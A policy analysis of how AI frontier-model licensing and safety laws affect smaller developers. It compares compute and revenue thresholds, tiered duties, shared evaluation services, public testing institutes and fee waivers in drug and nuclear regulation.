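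The companies still disagreed in August 2026, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI wanted a single federal standard that would replace state laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory tests, independent evaluation and government power to block high-risk models, and opposed overriding state laws unless the federal standard was at least as strong. Google proposed a government-supervised, industry-backed body to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open models, arguing that such models increase competition.

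Of these, Anthropic's position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs best. It already does much of what a strict licence would require, and it wants the same rules for every frontier developer. But a company that feared a catastrophe would ask for the same things, so its motive can't be inferred from its lobbying position alone. Anthropic also kept asking for strong regulation after losing about 19 days of Fable 5 sales, which is hard to explain if it only wanted protection from competitors.

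Research on capture in AI policy points mostly to a different danger. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Such interviews show how companies try to influence policy, but they cannot show that a particular rule would have been different without that influence.

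A critic who claims that a licence was captured would have to show that incumbents pushed for a particular requirement, that it made entry harder, and that it did little for safety. Nobody has shown all three for an AI rule, but the companies have had opportunities to influence the details. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the June order, and it is drafting a scale for rating safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has invited other developers to join, but a small company would have to spare an expert to take part. If regulators later adopted the scale, the companies that wrote it would already comply.

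## Could lighter duties for smaller developers remove the disadvantage?

Most AI safety laws already give small developers lighter treatment. Doing the same for licensing could remove much of their disadvantage, but only by exempting some of them from the security and safeguard requirements that make up much of the cost. Whether that is safe depends on how the law defines who qualifies.

### Compute, cost, revenue or capability

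A threshold based on training compute covers models that are likely to be powerful, regardless of what their developers can afford. It also misses abilities that come from compute used to run the model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation was based on the assumption that models improve mainly through ever larger pretraining runs (the first stage of training), and that recent events had undermined it. Two models with the same abilities can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, as Maldonado points out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

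A threshold based on training cost exempts larger training runs as chips get cheaper. California's SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million of compute at market prices. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $225 million. If that price fell by 56%, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would no longer cover it. Later developers with less money would then avoid a duty written for the first developers to train at that scale, even if their models were just as dangerous.

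Cost and compute both need rules about what to count. Casper and colleagues knew of only two published sets of guidelines. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large technology companies, wrote the first.

Eligibility for lighter duties could depend on revenue, which shows whether a developer can pay for compliance but not how dangerous its model is. Tested capability is the most direct measure of danger, but a developer learns the result only after training the model and paying for the tests.

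### Which developers the laws cover in late 2026

| Rule | Who it applies to | Who has heavier duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in compute | No separate tier | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
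| New York RAISE Act | As in California, except universities doing academic research | As in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with annual audits | Became law in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, unless they show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones | No revenue tier | In force |
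| US chip-export rule | Buyers of advanced AI chips in most countries | Those ordering more than about 1,700 chips a year | Issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 over concerns that its requirements would hold back innovation by the state's leading AI companies, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's successor was milder, and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

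The three state laws use compute to determine which models they cover and revenue to determine which developers bear the heavier duties. A developer with revenue below $500 million still has some duties if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires such a developer to publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, register with the state and hire an auditor.

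The division is similar in the other two states. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the basic transparency report applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But California's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

The Illinois law adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, so a subsidiary of a large company cannot claim to be small. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer in January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later.

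Europe's threshold is ten times lower and has no exemption for low revenue. Developers like MiniMax and Z.ai might therefore have duties for their largest models in Europe but none under the American state laws. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

Start-ups that adapt other companies' models seem mostly exempt. The Illinois law counts fine-tuning together with the original training run, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model using enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A start-up that makes small changes to a licensed supplier's model would probably fall outside that definition, though the wording is open to dispute. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are clearer, a company that modifies a model normally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification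 uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

The chip-export rule is the closest precedent for a small-user exemption under a compute licence, because it controlled the chips themselves. It capped sales to most countries, but a buyer could order up to about 1,700 of the leading chips a year without a licence, and these orders did not count towards its country's cap. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,700 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, well below the American threshold. But the limit applied to yearly purchases, and chips last several years. A buyer that ordered the maximum four years in a row would own 6,800 chips, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years.

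Fixed thresholds will also cover more developers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2026, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In October, the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and that Sacks thinks it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. Renting the chips for a run that size costs about $22.5 million, so his concern is reasonable, but the amount of harm would depend on what the bill required.

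### What happens at the line

A threshold can reduce a firm's profit when the firm grows. Suppose a duty that costs $10 million a year begins when a developer's revenue reaches $500 million, and the developer's profit before that cost is 10% of revenue. Its profit falls from $50 million to $40 million when it crosses the threshold, and doesn't return to $50 million until revenue reaches $600 million.

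This gap equals the cost of the duty divided by the profit margin. At a 10% margin, the light licence would create a gap of $17.5 million in revenue, the middle licence $126 million and the demanding licence $438 million.

Phasing in the duty can remove the gap. The last column below assumes that the duty's cost rises steadily from zero at $500 million of revenue to the full $10 million at $700 million.

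| Revenue, $ million | Profit with no duty | Profit with the full duty from $500 million | Profit with the duty phased in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Just above 500 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| 550 | 55 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 600 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| 700 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

In the phased version, each extra dollar of revenue brings ten cents of profit and adds five cents to the cost of the duty, so profit always rises with revenue. If the government phased the duty in over only $100 million of revenue, each extra dollar would add ten cents to the duty's cost, and profit would stay at $50 million until revenue reached $600 million. The phase-in therefore has to cover a wider range of revenue than the gap it replaces.

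A regulator's fee can rise smoothly like this, but a developer must pay for a whole audit. The government could instead divide the $10 million among four duties that begin at $500 million, $550 million, $600 million and $650 million in revenue. Each would cost $2.5 million, which a firm could recover with only $25 million in extra revenue. A grace period would also help fast-growing firms. If the duty began a year after a firm crossed $500 million, a firm growing 20% a year would have reached $600 million by then.

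*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the three tiers of FRONTIER, a federal bill introduced in July 2026. Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A large developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, register and pay for an annual audit. The top tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would cover roughly five companies and add continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. More tiers make each step smaller, but a firm entering the middle tier would still face several new duties at once.

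A compute threshold also creates a sudden jump in costs, but developers can avoid it more easily because they choose the size of their training runs. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could cut it to just below 10²⁶. This would save about $22.5 million in chip rental and the $13 million cost of the middle licence, but make the model slightly weaker.

A developer could also present one long training run as several separate projects. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* compares this to the way many people have split large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

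### Do firms really stay small?

French labour law provides the best-known test, because many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. These include setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees. They used this excess and a model of how firms choose their size to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

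"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates the total loss from French labor rules that apply to firms with 50 or more employees at 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall easily, or 1.3% if they could. Small firms gained the most, since they avoided the duties and faced weaker competition from larger firms. A threshold can therefore help small firms while discouraging them from growing.

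Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same rules also made firms less inventive. They found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below the 50-employee line. This might only show that unambitious firms stay small, so they also looked at how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Most firms innovated more, but those just below the line responded much less.

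Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from larger firms innovating less, because they pay the extra costs too. This effect may not apply to an AI licence, because a works council's budget grows with the payroll, while the cost of a licence is mostly fixed and would matter less as a developer grew.

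The rules also discouraged only small improvements. A firm that expected a big breakthrough would grow far beyond 50 employees, so the threshold hardly mattered to it. For the same reason, a start-up aiming directly at the frontier would probably ignore a $500 million revenue threshold. A mid-sized developer that expected to grow by 10% would have more reason to stay below it.

American rules for public companies involve sums closer to those in AI. Many apply only when a company's public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, exceeds a set amount. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, firms with a float of at least $75 million generally had to pay an outside auditor to check their financial controls. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), by Ewens, Xiao and Xu, compared the number of firms just below several such thresholds with the number expected if firm sizes were spread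 smoothly. It used the excess to estimate how much value firms would give up to avoid the rules.

One study estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1% of its market value, but the rules explained only a small part of the fall in the number of American public companies. The costs had more influence on whether private firms went public than on whether public firms went private.

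Both studies measure how firms behave near a threshold, and firms can sometimes stay below one without shrinking. A company can keep more shares with insiders, and a French employer can hire contractors instead of employees. An AI developer could similarly move compute into an activity the law does not count. This would create a cluster just below the threshold without making any model weaker or any company smaller.

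### The argument for revenue thresholds

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to use revenue alone to decide which developers get lighter duties. Its paper *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that small teams now train very expensive models, so neither compute nor training cost separates a start-up from a technology giant. It adds that a company with high revenue has found customers and can afford lawyers and auditors.

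They also think training costs are too hard to assign. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a model that another spent $40 million training, a regulator could count the cost as $10 million or $50 million. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that research before the final training run accounts for as much as 90% of a model's cost. If a law counted that research, a $100 million threshold could cover start-ups that spent only $10 million on the final run.

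These are good reasons for leaving training cost out of a licence. The case against using compute is weaker, because the developer or its cloud provider can usually count the operations in a training run, and a law can limit the count to operations the developer performed itself. Appenzeller and Perault are right that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but a fixed revenue threshold does too in an industry growing this fast.

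They also prefer very high thresholds. They suggest as one model a Texas proposal with a threshold of $100 billion in revenue. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, so that threshold would have exempted one of the main developers that safety rules are meant to cover.

A revenue threshold at any level would miss a well-funded company that sells nothing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* cites Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and valued at $32 billion. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have let such a company train frontier models without any duties until its revenue reached the threshold. *FRONTIER* closes part of this gap by applying its basic duties to every developer above 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the middle tier requires both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, a company with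 no revenue would still avoid the audit.

Since 2020, American securities regulators have generally exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from an outside audit of their financial controls, as long as the shares held by outside investors are worth less than $700 million. The exemption helps well-funded companies without revenue, such as biotechnology firms that spend years on research before they sell anything. Errors in these firms' accounts mainly hurt shareholders who chose to invest, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt people who had no dealings with its developer.

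Andreessen Horowitz would prefer to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The Carnegie Endowment paper argues that rules on use can be at least as burdensome as rules on development, and often much more so. Rules on development concentrate compliance in a few companies and leave everyone else freer to use the models. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model might therefore be better off if its supplier needed a licence than if the rules applied to use.

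### Small companies and dangerous models

An exemption for small companies assumes that their models are less dangerous, and legislators know this may not remain true. The findings in a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

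A small developer can get a capable model cheaply by starting from a large one. One method is distillation, which trains a model on the larger model's answers. Maldonado also lists pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its parameters less precisely. All three can keep much of the original's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

Appenzeller and Perault describe one such model, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about a million worked answers from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They estimate that the final training cost less than $1,000, although the research behind all the models involved cost closer to $1 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 buys less than 1/200,000 of the compute needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Any compute threshold low enough to cover that run would also cover thousands of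 harmless ones, which would make it unworkable.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording, according to Maldonado. A start-up can therefore distil a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer under any of the three state laws.

The risk from distilled models is smaller if the law controls the original model well. A distilled model usually gets its dangerous abilities from the original, so a licence could require the original's developer to test for those abilities, block large-scale copying and protect the weights. This would cost a frontier developer little and a start-up nothing. It would fail if the original were an open-weight model or came from a country without licensing. A start-up could also add a dangerous ability itself, for example by training a modest model on specialised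 biological data.

More efficient training creates the same problem more slowly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggests that it could weaken the link between compute and risk, perhaps gradually, which would give regulators time to respond. The Institute for Law & AI warned California that a threshold could become too broad, too narrow or both, and that legislators would probably leave out a way to update it unless somebody pressed for one. Under SB 53, a state department makes recommendations each year, but they take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

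### What a compute licence could safely waive

Mistaken exemptions do more harm under a licensing law than under a disclosure law. The public loses some information if California wrongly exempts a developer from publishing its safety framework. But if a licensing agency makes the same mistake with security and testing requirements, thieves or careless users could get a dangerous model that nobody has checked.

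The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy by having companies disclose what they know and the government check it. That is a reason to keep reporting duties for every developer above the compute threshold, including those with little revenue. The government knows least about new developers, and basic reports cost these companies very little.

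*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A compute licence and a fixed exemption from it are both prescriptive rules. An exemption based on a model's test results would go out of date more slowly than one based on revenue.

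The choice of which duties to waive makes a large difference to competition. Suppose the licensing threshold is low enough to cover a developer that rents chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. As before, the $22.5 million run is assumed to be the developer's only cost of entry besides the licence. The table applies the Cournot formula to four versions of the middle licence.

| What the developer has to do | Annual cost | Fall in N + 1 |
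|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition | $12.6 million | 20% |
| Pay no fee, skip the documentation and have the cheaper AAL-1 audit | $10.6 million | 18% |
| Test first, keep SL3 security for three months, then meet only the light conditions | $2.9 million | 6% |
| Meet only the light conditions from the start | $1.75 million | 4% |

The second version resembles much of what lawmakers offer small firms, and it would hardly help. Paperwork, fees and cheaper audits are the safest duties to relax. A government could safely waive costlier duties, such as security and thorough testing, only for a model that had turned out not to be dangerous.

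Under the third version, every developer above the threshold would pay for a short round of testing and an outside audit, and would protect the weights until the results came in. If the tests found no dangerous abilities, the stricter duties would end. The European rule that lets a developer show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones works similarly. The estimate assumes that the agency decides on time and that the developer can hire ten security staff for only three months, which might be difficult.

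Tests can also miss abilities that users later discover. For a closed model, the agency could repeat the tests after each major update and restore the stricter duties if necessary. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its tests would need to include attempts to add dangerous abilities through further training. These tests would cost more than the light licence allows for.

A full exemption for developers below the compute threshold is reasonable as long as the agency can raise or lower the threshold and counts the compute of related companies together. A fixed yearly allowance like the one in the chip-export rule would also need a limit on the total number of chips. The agency could still use revenue to decide who pays its fees, because a low fee does not make a model more dangerous.

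Lighter duties would give little relief to a small developer whose model turned out to be dangerous. The developer would need the same security and safeguards as a frontier developer, and would remain at a disadvantage unless someone else paid part of the cost.

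## Could shared evaluation services or subsidies cover the cost?

Free outside testing and a waived regulator's fee would only cut the annual cost of the middle licence from $12.6 million to $10.6 million. Most of the remaining cost is for the company's own staff, especially those working on security. Shared services and public money could cover some of that too, but only if governments offered far more than they did in 2026.

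### What ten developers could share

Developers that must all test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons can share one test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $3 million to write the questions, check them with specialists and build the software. Ten developers working separately would spend $30 million in total. If they shared one test, they would spend $3 million, or $300,000 each, and an eleventh could join at almost no extra cost. Developers can share safeguard filters and document templates in the same way.

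Several developers can store their model weights in one secure data centre without each needing a separate set of guards. Evaluators are harder to share, because an expert who spends a week on one model cannot spend the same week on another. Developers who shared evaluators would save on recruiting and training them, but not on the hours of testing.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that developers could save effort by exchanging safety information, but that doing so directly might break competition law. A government agency or private body would have to act as an intermediary.

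Some costs recur with every model, even when the test itself is free. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests can understate a model's hacking abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, if a model attempts each of a test's 500 tasks ten times, and each attempt uses $100 of compute, one run of the test would cost $500,000.

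The developer also has to act on the results, respond to incidents and decide which employees can copy the weights. An outside body could hardly do these jobs without running the company.

The table shows how far sharing could reduce the cost of the middle licence if shared tools halve the cost of internal evaluations, safeguard-building and documentation, and a shared facility halves the cost of security. Each row includes the savings from the rows above. The last column applies the Cournot formula to a developer that rents chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

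| Help for the developer | Annual cost | Fall in N + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.6 million | 20% |
| Free outside evaluation and no regulator's fee | $10.6 million | 18% |
| Shared tests, filters and templates | $8.5 million | 15% |
| Shared secure facility | $6.2 million | 11% |

About half the cost remains even in the last row.

### The British and American testing centres

The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public evaluator whose budget is known. It reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. The government allocated it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. Taxpayers fund the institute, so developers do not pay for its tests.

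The British AI testing lab mostly serves the largest developers, and start-ups have no right to have their models tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that frontier companies give the lab their models before release, and that its staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

The institute has tested models from less wealthy developers, but for its own research. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models and found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release without the developer's help, but a licence applicant needs the result before release, when only the developer has the weights.

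Inspect, the institute's free software for building and running tests, may help small developers more than the institute's own testing does. Developers can run it themselves, and other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that making Inspect the industry standard would significantly lower costs for new testing firms. Developers would gain if those firms then competed on price.

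The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

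$10 million would employ about 22 people at the $460,000 per person used earlier. It could instead pay for about 22 of the cheapest audits, at $450,000 each, if the centre spent it on nothing else.

The large companies come first here too. In May the leading American developers agreed to submit models for federal testing before release, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The centre has also evaluated models from DeepSeek, but it did so to study a Chinese competitor rather than to provide the company with a service.

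### Sandboxes, test facilities and non-profits

The European Union comes closest to promising small companies a place in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires every member state to set one up. Small companies get priority and generally do not pay. A participant that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for any harm it causes.

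Sandboxes can help a new company raise money. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied one that Britain's financial regulator opened in 2016. Companies that entered raised about 15% more capital over the next two years than companies that had not yet entered. However, the regulator chose the participants, so some of the difference may be because it picked better companies.

The European sandboxes suit a start-up selling a recruitment tool or a medical product better than one planning a frontier training run. The same is true of the EU's four networks of AI testing facilities, which cover farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. The Commission, member states and other partners committed more than €220 million to these networks, and small companies can often use them at a discount. The facilities check whether a farm robot works in a field, for example, but not whether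 a language model could help someone make a weapon.

The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most capable models to give outside evaluators free access to them, according to Fortune. This lowers the evaluator's costs, but the developer still pays for the computing power.

Non-profit evaluators are another possible source of free testing. METR, an American non-profit, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Such groups can do only as much as their donations fund. AVERI, the non-profit that promotes independent audits, has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder. That would pay for 16 people for a year at $460,000 each.

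In 2026, none of these bodies ran a service that tested small developers' frontier models on request, so their record cannot show whether free testing would bring in more developers.

### What happens when a free service is full?

Waiting for a free test can cost a developer more than paying for one. Suppose one team can test 12 models a year, requests arrive at random, and some tests take much longer than others. Under the standard queueing model, the average time from request to result is 1/(12 − r) years, where r is the number of requests per year.

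If a shared evaluation team receives six requests a year, a developer gets its result in two months on average, of which testing takes one month. With nine requests the average rises to four months, and with 11 it rises to a year, though the average testing time stays the same. The wait grows so fast because a team that is nearly always busy has little spare time to catch up after a long test.

With nine requests, the developer waits three months before testing starts. If it lost $5 million for each idle month, as in the earlier example, it would lose $15 million to avoid a $450,000 audit fee. A government could limit this loss by letting developers use an approved private evaluator whenever the public service misses a deadline.

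Officials have good reason to test the most capable models first, but small developers would then wait longest. About 30 models are expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027, which is more than the number of basic audits the American centre's whole budget would cover. Reserving some places for first-time applicants would help, but it would delay the testing of some riskier models.

More funding would not immediately increase the number of evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre partly because such a centre could recruit from the same pool of people as industry, which ordinary government offices struggle to do.

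### Keeping the questions secret

A shared test loses much of its value if the questions leak, because developers could train their models to pass. Leaks become more likely as more developers use the test. If each user has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 18% with ten users and 64% with 50.

One option is a shared service that tests developers' models for them. In July, NIST (2026), the American government's standards institute, launched a service that runs volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment. The design would suit small developers, but the first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the institute's announcement, so they would not show a developer whether its model could help with an attack.

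Hidden tests put first-time applicants at a disadvantage, because companies that have been through several evaluations know roughly what examiners look for. The testing body could publish practice questions of the same type and difficulty and keep the real ones secret.

Developers' secrets need protection too. If one evaluator held the weights of ten models, a single break-in could expose all ten. Evaluators can often test through an online connection and leave the weights with the developer, but some tests, such as retraining the model to see what it could learn, need deeper access.

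### Who pays the evaluator?

An auditor that depends on one large customer has more reason to please it than to please a start-up, so the conflict of interest can favour large developers as well as weaken safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that developers that opt in pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so neither side could choose the other.

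Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a pooled industry fund with independent managers. It cites as a precedent the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran at first. Independent management reduces the competition-law problem that Ball describes.

Ball prefers several private certifiers, authorised by the government, that would compete on cost and methods. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return courts could not hold them liable for some harms their users caused. Competition could make certification cheaper for small developers, but it could also reward the certifier with the least rigorous checks, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

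A change of ownership can give an evaluator a conflict of interest after the government has chosen it. In 2025 the US centre's predecessor picked the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. Government would design the tests and outside organisations would run them, according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*. A few months later Meta, which develops its own large models, bought 49% of Scale. Scale still works with the centre and published a test for chemical risks under their partnership in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A small rival of Meta might reasonably object to handing Scale an unreleased model, even if Scale's tests are sound.

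Public evaluators face political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others expect the arrangement to bring it more money.

The British institute has a different weakness, which is that it has no legal power to demand a model. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A licensing law could require applicants to submit their models, but a British law might not settle a dispute with Washington over an American model.

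### Letting AI systems do the compliance work

Automation could reduce the cost without a subsidy. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in January 2026, argues that future AI agents will do many compliance tasks cheaply. They could run safety tests, search for weaknesses in other models, monitor for incidents, write reports, train staff and follow changes in the law. The largest savings would be in cybersecurity, though not in guarding buildings.

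Other costs would remain. Some tests, such as those measuring how much a model helps an untrained person, need human experts. Automation also cannot shorten a 30-day waiting period set by law.

The paper proposes an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a rule until compliance is cheap. Its sample law concerns the unauthorised export of model weights. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in compute and that either make an untrained person at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%. Every covered firm would also have to be able to buy the test on fair terms for $10,000 or less.

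That price is about a forty-fifth of the cheapest current audit, so almost any developer above the $10 million line could afford it. The numbers in the sample are placeholders, but they show that such a clause would be hard to apply. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to see it correctly identify about 300 dangerous models in a row, and there may never be that many suitable models to try it on.

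The test would also raise false alarms. If developers submitted 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, a test with error rates of 1% would flag about 20 dangerous models and ten harmless ones. About a third of the flagged developers would then face unnecessary restrictions until somebody checked the result. The sample law allows for this by requiring a summary that humans can review, but the review would cost more than $10,000 if it resembled a current audit.

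Timing is a bigger objection. A model that can help make a pathogen might arrive before a cheap, reliable test for it, and until that test existed, the law would not apply. The paper acknowledges this and says the choice depends on whether legislators worry more about regulating too early or too late. For a licence meant to prevent catastrophes, it would be safer to apply the rule to frontier developers immediately and use the trigger only for smaller ones.

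The sample clause also limits only the price of the test that determines whether a model is covered. A developer whose model failed the test would still have to protect the weights. The paper suggests subsidising the test for smaller developers and approving several suppliers so that no single one could charge high prices.

Automation by itself might not narrow the gap between large and small developers. Frontier companies get the best AI agents first, sometimes months before anyone else. Even if agents halved everyone's compliance costs, the middle licence would still take a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's, although the amount would be easier to afford.

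### How drug regulators help small applicants

Drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications, and the law waives the fee for some small companies. In the 2025 financial year, the full fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. A company can get a waiver for its first application if it has fewer than 500 employees, counting affiliates, and no approved drug on the market, but it pays the full fee for its second.

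The waiver matters to a company with little cash, but it covers only a small part of the cost of approval. Investors or partners usually pay for the much more expensive clinical trials, so the survival of small biotechnology firms is weak evidence that the waiver works.

An AI developer may need approval for a new model every year, so a fee waiver for the first application would help it only once. The regulator's fee is also only 8% of the cost of the middle licence and less than 5% of the cost of the demanding one.

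Fees can also help small companies by paying for more reviewers. Carpenter and colleagues found that experienced drug companies' advantage in getting fast approvals halved after fees began in 1992. If fee waivers left the agency short of money, small applicants could lose more from slower reviews than they saved in fees. The FDA avoids this by charging other companies enough to meet its revenue target.

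Makers of generic drugs pay an annual fee that depends on how many approved products they own. These were the approximate fees for the 2025 financial year:

| Approved generic drugs | Annual fee | Fee per drug at the bottom of the tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| 6 to 19 | $760,000 | $126,000 |
| 20 or more | $1.9 million | $95,000 |

The smallest companies pay a tenth of the full annual fee, but a company with one drug still pays twice as much per drug as a company with 20. A company with 200 drugs pays less than $10,000 per drug. A sixth approval also quadruples a company's annual fee, which gives a company with five drugs some reason not to seek another. Every applicant pays the same filing fee for each new generic drug, about $320,000 in 2025.

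Tiers like these reduce what small companies pay, but the amounts alone do not show whether more companies entered the market. Economists would need to compare entry before and after Congress introduced the tiers in 2017, but other changes to generic-drug approval around the same time make that difficult.

### Reactor designers and their vouchers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges applicants for each hour its staff spend on a review. Under a 2024 law, developers of advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate since October 2025, about $150 an hour instead of about $320. The discount would save a developer about $17 million on a 100,000-hour review.

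The applicant's own costs can be far larger. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design certification. A $17 million discount would have covered about 3% of that. The US Department of Energy gave NuScale much more help through a cost-sharing agreement worth more than $200 million.

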